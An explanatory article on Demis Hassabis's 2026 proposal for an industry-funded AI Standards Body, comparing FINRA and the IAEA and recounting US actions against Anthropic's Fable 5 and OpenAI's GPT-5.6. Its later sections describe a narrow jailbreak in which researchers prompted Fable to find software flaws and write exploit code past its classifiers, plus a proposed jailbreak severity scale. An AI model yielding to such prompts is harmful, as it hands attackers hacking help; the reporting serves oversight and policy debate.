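# Demis Hassabis's 2026 proposal for an AGI watchdog and his departure as chief executive of Google DeepMind

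## Hassabis, Google DeepMind, and how FINRA and the IAEA work

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, published an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposing that the United States set up a body to test the most capable AI models before their release. On 5 August he stepped down as chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. On 12 August the Wall Street Journal reported that he had spent his last weeks in the job discussing a new safety body with US officials and the heads of other AI labs. According to the Chinese summary in 凤凰网科技's *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026), the newspaper's unnamed sources added that he had compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when talking to his peers. The IAEA, based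 in Vienna, sends inspectors to check that countries do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons.

Hassabis modelled his proposed organisation on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them. His essay never mentions the IAEA. He called the organisation a "Standards Body"; the word "watchdog" appeared in the headline of Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). FINRA is a membership organisation of brokerage firms, while the IAEA is an agency of some 180 governments. Both send out inspectors, but they have little else in common, so a regulator for AI would look very different depending on which of them it copied.

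### Hassabis and Google DeepMind

Hassabis started out programming AI for computer games and studied computer science at Cambridge. He then did a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, on memory and imagination, as he told his Google colleague James Manyika in an interview, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026). He founded DeepMind with two partners in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026).

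DeepMind became famous for two programs, AlphaGo and AlphaFold. AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many for any computer to check one by one, so the program learned which moves were plausible and looked only at those. AlphaFold applied a similar idea to predicting protein shapes. A protein begins as a string of amino acids and folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does in the body. Over thirty or forty years, biologists had worked out some 150,000 of these shapes with expensive equipment. By 2020, AlphaFold 2 had learned from them to predict an unfamiliar protein's shape within seconds. DeepMind then ran it on all 200 million known proteins and put the results in a free database. Hassabis won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, with his colleague John Jumper and the American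 biochemist David Baker. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, which Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) describes as Alphabet's AI drug discovery spinoff.

Google DeepMind dates from 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, chose Hassabis to lead it and to build the general AI systems behind the company's next products, according to *Google DeepMind*, the two men's message to staff at the time. The lab built the Gemini models, which by August 2026 ran the AI answers in Google Search and a chat app with more than 950 million monthly users. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, gives that figure, and in it Hassabis calls his lab "the AI engine room of Google". When he wrote the July essay, he was running one of the few organisations that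 his Standards Body would test.

The essay is about the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hassabis defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. One test he suggested to Manyika was to train a system on nothing later than 1910 and see whether it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. His verdict on the systems of the day was "clearly no". In July he nevertheless thought AGI was "probably only a few short years away", and that timetable matters for the choice between a national regulator and an international one.

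### How FINRA works

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces an industry's rules while a government agency supervises it. The industry pays for it and firms have to join, which distinguishes an SRO from a trade association with a code of conduct. According to Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Congress has also chosen this arrangement for futures trading, the reliability of the power grid and horse racing. Those examples undercut Kahn's (2026) claim in *A FINRA for AI?* that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to oversee such bodies. Some other agency could supervise an SRO for AI.

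FINRA took its present form in 2007, when a brokers' self-regulatory organisation from the 1930s merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. FINRA's *2025 Industry Snapshot* describes it as a private, not-for-profit membership organisation, separate from the government, with a duty under federal law to supervise its members. Nearly every firm that trades securities with the American public must belong. Brokers take FINRA's threats seriously because they cannot simply resign and keep trading with the public. In April 2026 the membership included 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026).

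FINRA receives no taxpayer money. Most of its income comes from three fees, charged on a firm's revenue, its trading, and the number and roles of its registered staff (Federal Register, 2024). For 2026 it budgeted operating revenues of $1,623 million after rebates (FINRA, 2026). Its income varies with market activity. Fees rose with trading volume in 2025, and the annual report records $150 million in rebates to member firms (FINRA, 2026). FINRA accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts their use (FINRA, 2026), so that it has less reason to fine firms to cover its own expenses.

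The board mixes people from the industry with people from outside it, and the exact balance has shifted. Early in 2026 FINRA gave the numbers as 12 public governors and 10 from industry, plus the chief executive, and Thomas uses the same 12 and 10. By August the board page at FINRA listed 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. Public governors therefore outnumbered the industry's by one but made up only half of the 22 seats. (The board may have up to 25 members, and any extra seats go to the public side.)

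A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a broker or a self-regulatory organization, but can have had a career in finance. The public governors in August included a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors, three from large firms and three from small ones, so the 156 large firms elect as many governors as the 2,847 small firms. Apart from the chief executive, the board appoints all the other governors, including the public ones, from a list that its own nominating committee draws up. The chair in 2026, Scott Curtis, was the chief operating officer of a member firm, Raymond James Financial, when the firms re-elected him in July.

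FINRA cannot make binding rules alone. It files each proposed change with the SEC, which publishes it, takes public comments and then approves or rejects it. For example, the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) reports that FINRA filed amendments to two of its rules on raising capital on 22 January, and the SEC issued the notice five days later. Some changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page lists one from November 2026, on how trading resumes after a market-wide halt. The SEC can also rewrite or delete a self-regulatory organization's existing rules on its own initiative. Thomas traces the need for government approval to the constitutional doctrine of private nondelegation, under which a private body's rules cannot take effect unless the government consents.

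FINRA registers individual brokers, examines firms' records and practices, and brings disciplinary cases against firms and brokers that break its rules or the federal securities laws. It can fine them, suspend them, or expel them from the business. Anyone who loses a case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

### How the IAEA works

The IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's speech at the United Nations in December 1953 and began work in 1957. Only states can join, and their governments fund and run it, so the account in 凤凰网科技 is wrong to call it a non-governmental watchdog. All member states meet once a year in a General Conference, and a 35-state Board of Governors makes most of the decisions that affect inspections. The agency helps countries use nuclear technology for power, medicine and farming, and verifies that they do not divert nuclear material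 to weapons.

The IAEA can fully inspect a country only under a safeguards agreement, a contract between the two that is separate from membership in the agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude one covering all its nuclear material. More than 180 states have done so.

Under such an agreement, the state first declares how much uranium and plutonium it has, in what form, and at which sites. It records every transfer and reports it to the IAEA. Inspectors then check these records against the material. They count and weigh items, take samples for analysis, and leave seals and cameras so that they can tell on the next visit whether anyone has moved anything. The aim is to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough to make a bomb, before anyone has time to make one. The agency sets that quantity at 8 kilograms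 for plutonium.

This system long had a large gap, because inspectors spent nearly all their effort on what states had chosen to declare. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the declared sites they had been visiting. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a state supplies much more information and admits inspectors at short notice to places where it has declared no nuclear material. The protocol is voluntary, and some states have declined to sign it.

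The IAEA cannot impose sanctions itself. If the Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its agreement, the agency's Statute directs the Board to call on the state to fix the violation and to report the case to the UN Security Council. The Board can also cut off the agency's technical help. The Security Council decides whether to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

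The IAEA went through each part of this procedure with North Korea. In 1992 inspectors found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. The agency asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the Board reported it to the Security Council. North Korea left the IAEA the next year and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and in 2006 it exploded its first nuclear device. Inspectors had caught the discrepancy early, but nobody then forced the country to comply.

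Inspectors have less access in states that never signed the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the IAEA, but inspectors see only the facilities those governments have agreed to open. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) accept inspections at civil sites of their own choosing, and the IAEA does not inspect their arsenals.

### The two models applied to AI

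| | FINRA | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Brokerage firms doing business in the US | About 180 governments |
| Where the authority comes from | A US statute, with the SEC as supervisor | Treaties and agreements that each state signs |
| What inspectors examine | Firms' records, conduct and staff | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it |
| What follows a breach | Fines, suspension or expulsion, with appeal to the SEC and the courts | A report to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions |

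If the watchdog followed FINRA's model, its members would be the AI laboratories, and there would be very few of them. FINRA spreads its costs over some 3,000 firms, so it can displease any one of them without endangering its budget. A body for frontier AI models, the most capable in existence at a given time, might depend on half a dozen labs for its funding. Thomas would reduce their influence by charging the companies that rent out computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. Thomas would also have the labs elect governors jointly, once there are enough labs, instead of each holding a seat. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would get no vote.

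A watchdog modeled on the IAEA would have governments as members, each answering for the laboratories on its territory. In principle, it could cover cases that an SRO cannot. Kahn points out that a condition for selling in the US market does not apply to a model that another state builds for its own armed forces. The nuclear precedent is only modestly encouraging, though, because the states that already had nuclear weapons kept them exempt from inspection. The United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, would start from a similar bargaining position.

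A national body would have less reach than an international one, but it could get its legal authority sooner. Congress could create an SRO for AI with a single statute. Thomas thinks compulsory membership would require legislation, but he wants the president to start a voluntary version immediately under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national defence. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would need many governments to agree. More than sixteen years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the entry into force of the treaty that made full safeguards a general obligation. Anyone who expects AGI within a few years therefore has good reason to start with a national body, and Hassabis presents his as a starting point for shared international standards. Perhaps he sees FINRA as the model for the first version and something like the IAEA as the eventual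 goal, which would reconcile the essay with the reported comparison, but he does not make that link in the essay.

Inspection is the hardest part of the nuclear model to apply to AI. Eight kilograms of plutonium is the same quantity in any country, and an inspector can weigh it. An AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, and its danger depends on what it can do, which testers have to find out by trying. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, argue that no settled science exists for this: tests become too easy, uncertainty in the results goes unreported, and a certificate goes out of date when the system changes. The closest equivalent to nuclear accounting would be to measure the computation used in training. Thomas proposes starting with that measure, with membership for any developer whose model took at least 10²⁶ arithmetical operations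 to train, but concedes that it shows the scale of the training and not the model's abilities.

FINRA's examiners would find the work unfamiliar too. They mostly look at how a firm behaves, whereas the Standards Body's main task would be to test products before they go on sale, which is closer to approving a new drug. The results would also be more sensitive than a broker's records, because a thorough test of whether a model can help design a pathogen or break into a power grid may produce knowledge that is dangerous in itself. Nguyen and colleagues observe that no FINRA examination has yielded a national security asset, and they expect a body with early access to every leading model to become a prime target for spies. The problem would be worse for an international inspectorate, because its staff would come from rival states. Thomas rules out foreign firms as members of a US body partly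 because foreign nationals could not get the security clearances needed for cyber and biological tests.

Hassabis's plan has labs share their models up to 30 days before release, so a model that a company keeps for its own use would never come up for review. Thomas calls for access to such internal systems, as do Nguyen and colleagues. A regulator that sees only what labs choose to release would be in much the same position as the IAEA before 1991, which checked declared nuclear material carefully but knew little about the rest, including Iraq's secret programme.

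A FINRA for AI would have a strong penalty for breaches once testing became compulsory, because a model that failed could not be sold in the United States. Thomas suggests milder measures for ordinary cases, such as extra tests for a borderline model, and would leave heavy fines and the withdrawal of models already on the market to the supervising agency. During the voluntary phase that Hassabis wants first, a lab that ignored the body would lose little beyond prestige. An agency modelled on the IAEA could report a violation to the Security Council, but the United States and China could each veto any measure against their own laboratories.

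## What Hassabis proposed for AGI oversight before July 2026

Hassabis had been calling for outside checks on AI for years before he published the July essay. In an October 2023 interview, he suggested an AI counterpart to the IAEA and imagined putting models through thousands of safety tests. Before that, he and his co-founders had tried to limit what Google could do with DeepMind's work. Much of the July proposal had therefore appeared earlier, though the American leadership and the comparison with FINRA were late additions.

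### Attempts to limit Google's control, 2014 to 2021

DeepMind's founders obtained two promises from Google when they sold it the lab in 2014. Google signed a contract not to use the lab's technology for military purposes, according to the Time interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). It also agreed to an ethics board. In 2019 the Economist's sister magazine 1843 reported that a confidential agreement gave this board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology if the lab ever built it.

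Google never named the board's members. They first met in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and Musk took part. A few months later he helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor, and the board seems never to have met again.

The founders then looked for a way to make DeepMind largely independent while Google's parent kept funding it. Google's reorganisation in 2015 gave them an opening, because the new holding company, Alphabet, could own DeepMind without Google running it. Sebastian Mallaby, who had unusual access to Hassabis for his biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), wrote in the magazine Colossus that the two sides got as far as a term sheet in 2016, which sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers draft the binding contract. No contract followed. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the founders had wanted a legal structure like those nonprofit groups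 use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google had called off the talks, and DeepMind's managers had told staff that April.

DeepMind had little bargaining power because it would have needed Google's money and computers even if it were independent. It lost about £477 million in 2019 and relied on Alphabet to cover the shortfall. Perrigo adds that building AGI takes computing power that only a few technology giants have, which gives Google more leverage over Hassabis "than he might like to admit".

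The military pledge did not last either. By 2025 Google was selling its services, including DeepMind's AI, to the armed forces of the United States and Israel. When Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised, he said he had not. He argued that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could assume democratic values would win. He added that anyone could now download capable models and use them for anything. Those may be good reasons for a change of policy, but they also show how easily the original promise could be dropped, since it was an agreement between a lab and its owner with no outside authority to enforce it.

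### The climate panel, CERN and the IAEA, 2023 to 2025

In November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hassabis told Perrigo that he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things". He compared some people in his field to experimenters who do not realise they are holding dangerous material. He was advising colleagues and did not propose an institution. In May 2023 he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

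Hassabis gave an interview that October, shortly before the British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In the interview, published as *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (Milmo, 2023), he described three institutions that might follow one another. The first would resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists assess published research and report to governments. The IPCC has no power to regulate. Hassabis wanted to start with "a scientific and research agreement with reports", and then "build up from there".

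The next step would be an international centre for AI safety research, which he likened to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. European governments founded CERN in 1954 to rebuild their science after the war, and 23 member states pay for it, according to Chatham House. The last step, which he qualified with "maybe" and "one day", would be an equivalent of the IAEA, "which actually audits these things". He told The Guardian that none of these comparisons applied directly to AI, but that existing institutions offered valuable lessons.

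In the same interview, almost three years before he proposed the Standards Body, Hassabis described an idea much closer to the 2026 plan. He imagined a battery of 1,000 or even 10,000 tests, with a safety "Kitemark" for finished models that passed. The Kitemark is a British quality mark for products, such as crash helmets and fire extinguishers, that an independent body has tested. He did not say who would run the tests, whether a developer could sell a model that failed, or how the mark would fit in with the three international bodies.

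Other people in the industry were proposing similar institutions. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that efforts to build superintelligence would probably need something like an IAEA. Two days after the Guardian printed Milmo's interview, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a panel modelled on the IPCC to assess the scientific evidence. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and his co-authors included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI lab Anthropic. The Guardian reported that British officials supported the idea but apparently thought the United Nations should oversee the panel.

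Part of this soon happened. The governments at Bletchley commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose team published the first full edition in January 2025. That may be why the climate panel had dropped out of Hassabis's list when he returned to the subject the next month. NDTV's *Google DeepMind CEO On What Keeps Him Up At Night* (2025) quotes his February remarks, in which he again described three institutions:

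- A "CERN for AGI" would bring researchers from different countries together at the frontier of AGI development, to make that work as safe as possible.
- An institute like the IAEA would "monitor unsafe projects" and deal with them.
- A body involving many countries would stand over both. He called it a "technical UN".

This plan was more ambitious than his 2023 one. The CERN-style centre he proposed then was to study safety, while the new one would work on the frontier of AGI, as his own company and its rivals were competing to do. He also now said the centre would have to be paired with an inspectorate, which he had earlier treated as a distant possibility. But he did not define an unsafe project, or say what the monitor could do if a country refused to stop one. The IAEA has never had the power to force a state to stop a project, as North Korea showed.

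He was also pessimistic about getting governments to agree. At the AI summit in Paris that same month, the United States and Britain declined to sign a joint statement that critics had already faulted for lacking enforceable commitments. Hassabis said there that rules for AGI had "to be international", because otherwise nations would compete, but Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports that he had no specific plan for achieving this cooperation. He cited climate policy as a bad sign. The precedent was awkward for him because he had taken the climate panel as his starting point, and decades of agreed science had not produced prompt collective action.

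For the rest of 2025 he talked more about standards than about new organisations. In April he told Perrigo that the world needed international standards on how developers build AI systems, what goals they give them, and how people deploy and use them. He said the question of cooperation between countries, companies and researchers kept him awake at night. In June, at the South by Southwest festival in London, he called international cooperation necessary but "difficult" in "today's geopolitical context", according to Geo News' *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025). He also asked for "smart, adaptable regulation", which Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind chief urges smarter AI regulation* explains as rules that would change as the technology did. This request mattered more for the July plan than the technical UN did.

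### January to June 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing larger models, to let regulation and society catch up, if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied. He said he had always dreamed that the field would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near, and he mentioned CERN again. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange. His answer did not commit Google to a pause, because Chang's question assumed that all the others would agree, but it shows that he accepted the idea of a coordinated slowdown six months before he included one in the essay.

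Hassabis also shared a stage with Amodei at Davos, where he put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50%, while Amodei expected AI at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027. Both wanted governments to cooperate on safety standards, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*. In February, at an AI summit in India, Hassabis worried that existing institutions might not be strong enough for what was coming. He noted that AI, as a digital technology, would cross borders and affect nearly everyone, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*.

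Hassabis gave his fullest public account before the essay during a conversation at Stanford in May with the university's president, Jonathan Levin. McDowell (2026) published the transcript on 18 June. Levin asked whether the labs, now in "breakneck competition", should still regulate themselves or whether the government should step in.

Hassabis began by saying that if he could have "waved a magic wand", the best researchers would have built AGI together in something like CERN, checking each other's ideas and understanding each step before taking the next. AGI might have arrived ten years later, but people would not have had to wait for the benefits, because the researchers could have split off specialised systems such as AlphaFold along the way. He said chatbots ended that hope. To his surprise, models could learn language from the internet without first acting in the physical world or a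 simulation. That gave companies a commercial product they could improve with more engineering and money, and a race began. In 2025 he had advocated setting up a CERN for AGI, but at Stanford he described it as a chance the field had missed.

Hassabis saw two races, one between companies and another between countries, chiefly the United States and China. He called the companies' position a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose two labs have new models almost ready. Both would prefer that each spend another month on safety, but if only one does, it loses customers. Each therefore has a reason to release early, even if its leaders are sincerely worried. Hassabis said the lab leaders discussed safety with one another and that nobody wanted a catastrophe. But he said "a defector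 has some advantage", which produces a race to the bottom, and he thought "some form of government involvement" was part of the answer.

The argument supports a rule that binds all the leading labs. It supports a voluntary scheme less well, because a lab that skips the checks keeps its advantage. A national rule also would not end the race between countries, which Hassabis had cited in Paris as his reason for wanting international rules.

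His other concern was the speed of progress. Something new appeared every week, he said, and a rule written two years earlier would be "ancient history" and almost certainly wrong. Leading scientists could not agree on even a short list of checks, because the science was unsettled and lagged behind progress in AI. Regulation therefore had to be "light, fleet-footed" and able to follow the real risks as they emerged. He thought the leading labs should probably inform it, since they saw developments first. This reasoning favours a technical body that can keep revising its tests over a statute that lists them. The regulated companies, including his own, would also have a large part in deciding what the regulator looks for.

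Hassabis told Levin that he had some ideas about this and would probably talk about them later in the year. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), published on 26 May, he said he was discussing possible safety measures with the heads of other top labs but declined to give specifics. He welcomed a possible executive order on testing models before release, saying that safety work needed to speed up and that this was a good moment to "strike while the iron is hot". According to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*, he and Amodei also called for a US-led coalition on AI at the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, before the July essay. He had by then publicly moved towards American leadership, though still as part of an alliance.

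### What had changed by July 2026

In the essay, Hassabis proposed that the United States take the first step alone, arguing that its economic and technical standing put it in a good position to do so, and left international standards for later. He did not explain why he had changed the order since Paris, but his remarks in between suggest a reason. He had been saying for more than a year that international agreement was hard to reach, and the US government had meanwhile become interested in testing models. He told Axios that the administration's improvised restrictions on Anthropic's models in June had been "a bit of a wake-up call".

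He also changed what the overseers would examine. The monitor he described in 2025 would have watched for unsafe projects, which could have included work that a lab or a government never meant to release. Its inspectors would have had to find such a project and then persuade others that it was unsafe. The Standards Body would test models that labs were about to put on the market, a task that was easier to define because a benchmark score can determine which models need a review. But a review shortly before release comes after the lab has paid to train the model.

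The plan no longer included a joint laboratory. Hassabis still wrote of "bringing the best minds together", but the labs would keep building AGI separately and in competition. The closest thing left to the collaboration he had hoped for was a provision allowing the Standards Body to coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough. In the January question, Chang had assumed that every company in the world was willing to stop. An American body would have to get that agreement from the labs itself, including any labs in China.

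## April to early July 2026: emergency US controls and rival plans for oversight

Washington's interest in testing AI models grew out of alarm over Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that could find and exploit security flaws in software. The Information reported that the company shared it only with selected partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a later version, Mythos 5, as better at such work than any other model and "all but the most skilled human security experts". The partners were to use these abilities for defence, but a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service could use the same abilities to attack.

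The Trump administration came into office opposed to government testing of AI. On his first day, Trump revoked a Biden-era requirement that companies share safety test results with the government. His administration later changed the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which had been set up to evaluate AI models, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026), the administration was changing course by early May. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI to test their models before release. It said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an executive order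 under which companies would release risky models only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before it can be sold.

CAISI was poorly equipped for such a role. The administration had just dismissed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after a few days in the job. In January Congress had approved up to $10 million to expand the centre, which would pay for about ten good AI engineers for a year at Thomas's estimate of about $1 million each. This shortage of money and staff is a large part of the case for an industry-funded testing body.

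### The June order

The White House planned for Trump to sign an order in the Oval Office in late May and invited the heads of AI companies to attend. It cancelled the event after a night of lobbying by Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical text. The main change was to cut the time the government would have to examine a model from up to 90 days to up to 30.

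The order's third section, on new models, gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to prepare classified tests that measure how well a model can hack, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the US government's own, decides which models qualify after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and other security officials.

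By the same deadline, officials had to design a voluntary procedure for developers. Under the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer could ask whether a model it was still building would be covered. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days, and together they would choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. The 30-day limit applies only to the period before those partners receive the model, so the public might wait longer.

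The order also states that nothing in its section on new models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for them. That ruled out the FDA-style system Hassett had described, at least under this order. But the clause applies only to that section. It does not affect the government's powers over AI companies under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

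The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would escape the designation if its hacking ability were mediocre. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, pointed out that developers might not know beforehand whether their models would qualify, because the criteria are secret. The public would also not get to comment on the criteria, as it usually can when a federal agency sets standards. The firm also expected foreign developers to hesitate before giving a model to an American intelligence agency. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said it was not really voluntary, a complaint that looked stronger by the end of the month.

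### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anyone who got round the safeguards completely would have had something close to Mythos.

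At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality as they logged on, so it shut both models down for everyone.

The directive relied on export control law, which lets the government require a licence before sensitive goods or technology go to foreigners. American rules have long treated sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, which would explain why the ban applied to people in Anthropic's offices. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a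 US official confirmed where the letter had come from.

The government cited national security. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Bove also cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. The two sides already distrusted each other. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

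Anthropic complied and protested the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the threat and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and the flaws it found were minor and already known. The company said testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards and had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. It doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and argued that if one were enough to recall a product, nobody could release a new model.

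On 30 June, Anthropic gave a fuller account. It said the government had acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws. In one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the episode showed a weakness in Fable's safeguards but not a new danger. However, Anthropic's own product was at stake, and the government did not publish its own analysis.

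The government lifted the controls after Anthropic made a technical fix and a set of promises. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fable came back on 1 July, nineteen days after the letter.

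Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power to test them. Through an export ban, the government thus obtained much of what it had asked companies to offer voluntarily under the June order.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

Before the Fable dispute was over, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to hold back a model before its launch. An unnamed source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to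 be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

Two days later OpenAI gave access to about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The company sent the government a list of proposed customers and received comments on it. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives told WIRED they could not share details of how the White House approved the names.

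In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version of the model, Sol, found flaws in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack unaided. It therefore stayed below the level that OpenAI classes as critical. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) accepts the restriction as the quickest way to a general release but argues that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others.

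The wider launch followed on 9 July, after CAISI did more testing and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington for meetings. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, but a White House official objected to the term. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing the June order's clause on mandatory licensing and adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

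The official was technically right, because no law or order had compelled OpenAI to wait. But the Commerce Department had just shut down the best product of OpenAI's main competitor overnight, so refusing the request would have been risky. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, described an informal system with no consistent rules. Critics also worried that officials could favour one company over another, since they had published no criteria and companies had no way to appeal.

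The Fable dispute had exposed a more basic problem, which was that nobody had agreed on how bad a jailbreak had to be before a government should act. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can already do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
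- how easily someone else could find it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale might have settled the matter quickly, though the government would still have needed testers it trusted to do the scoring.

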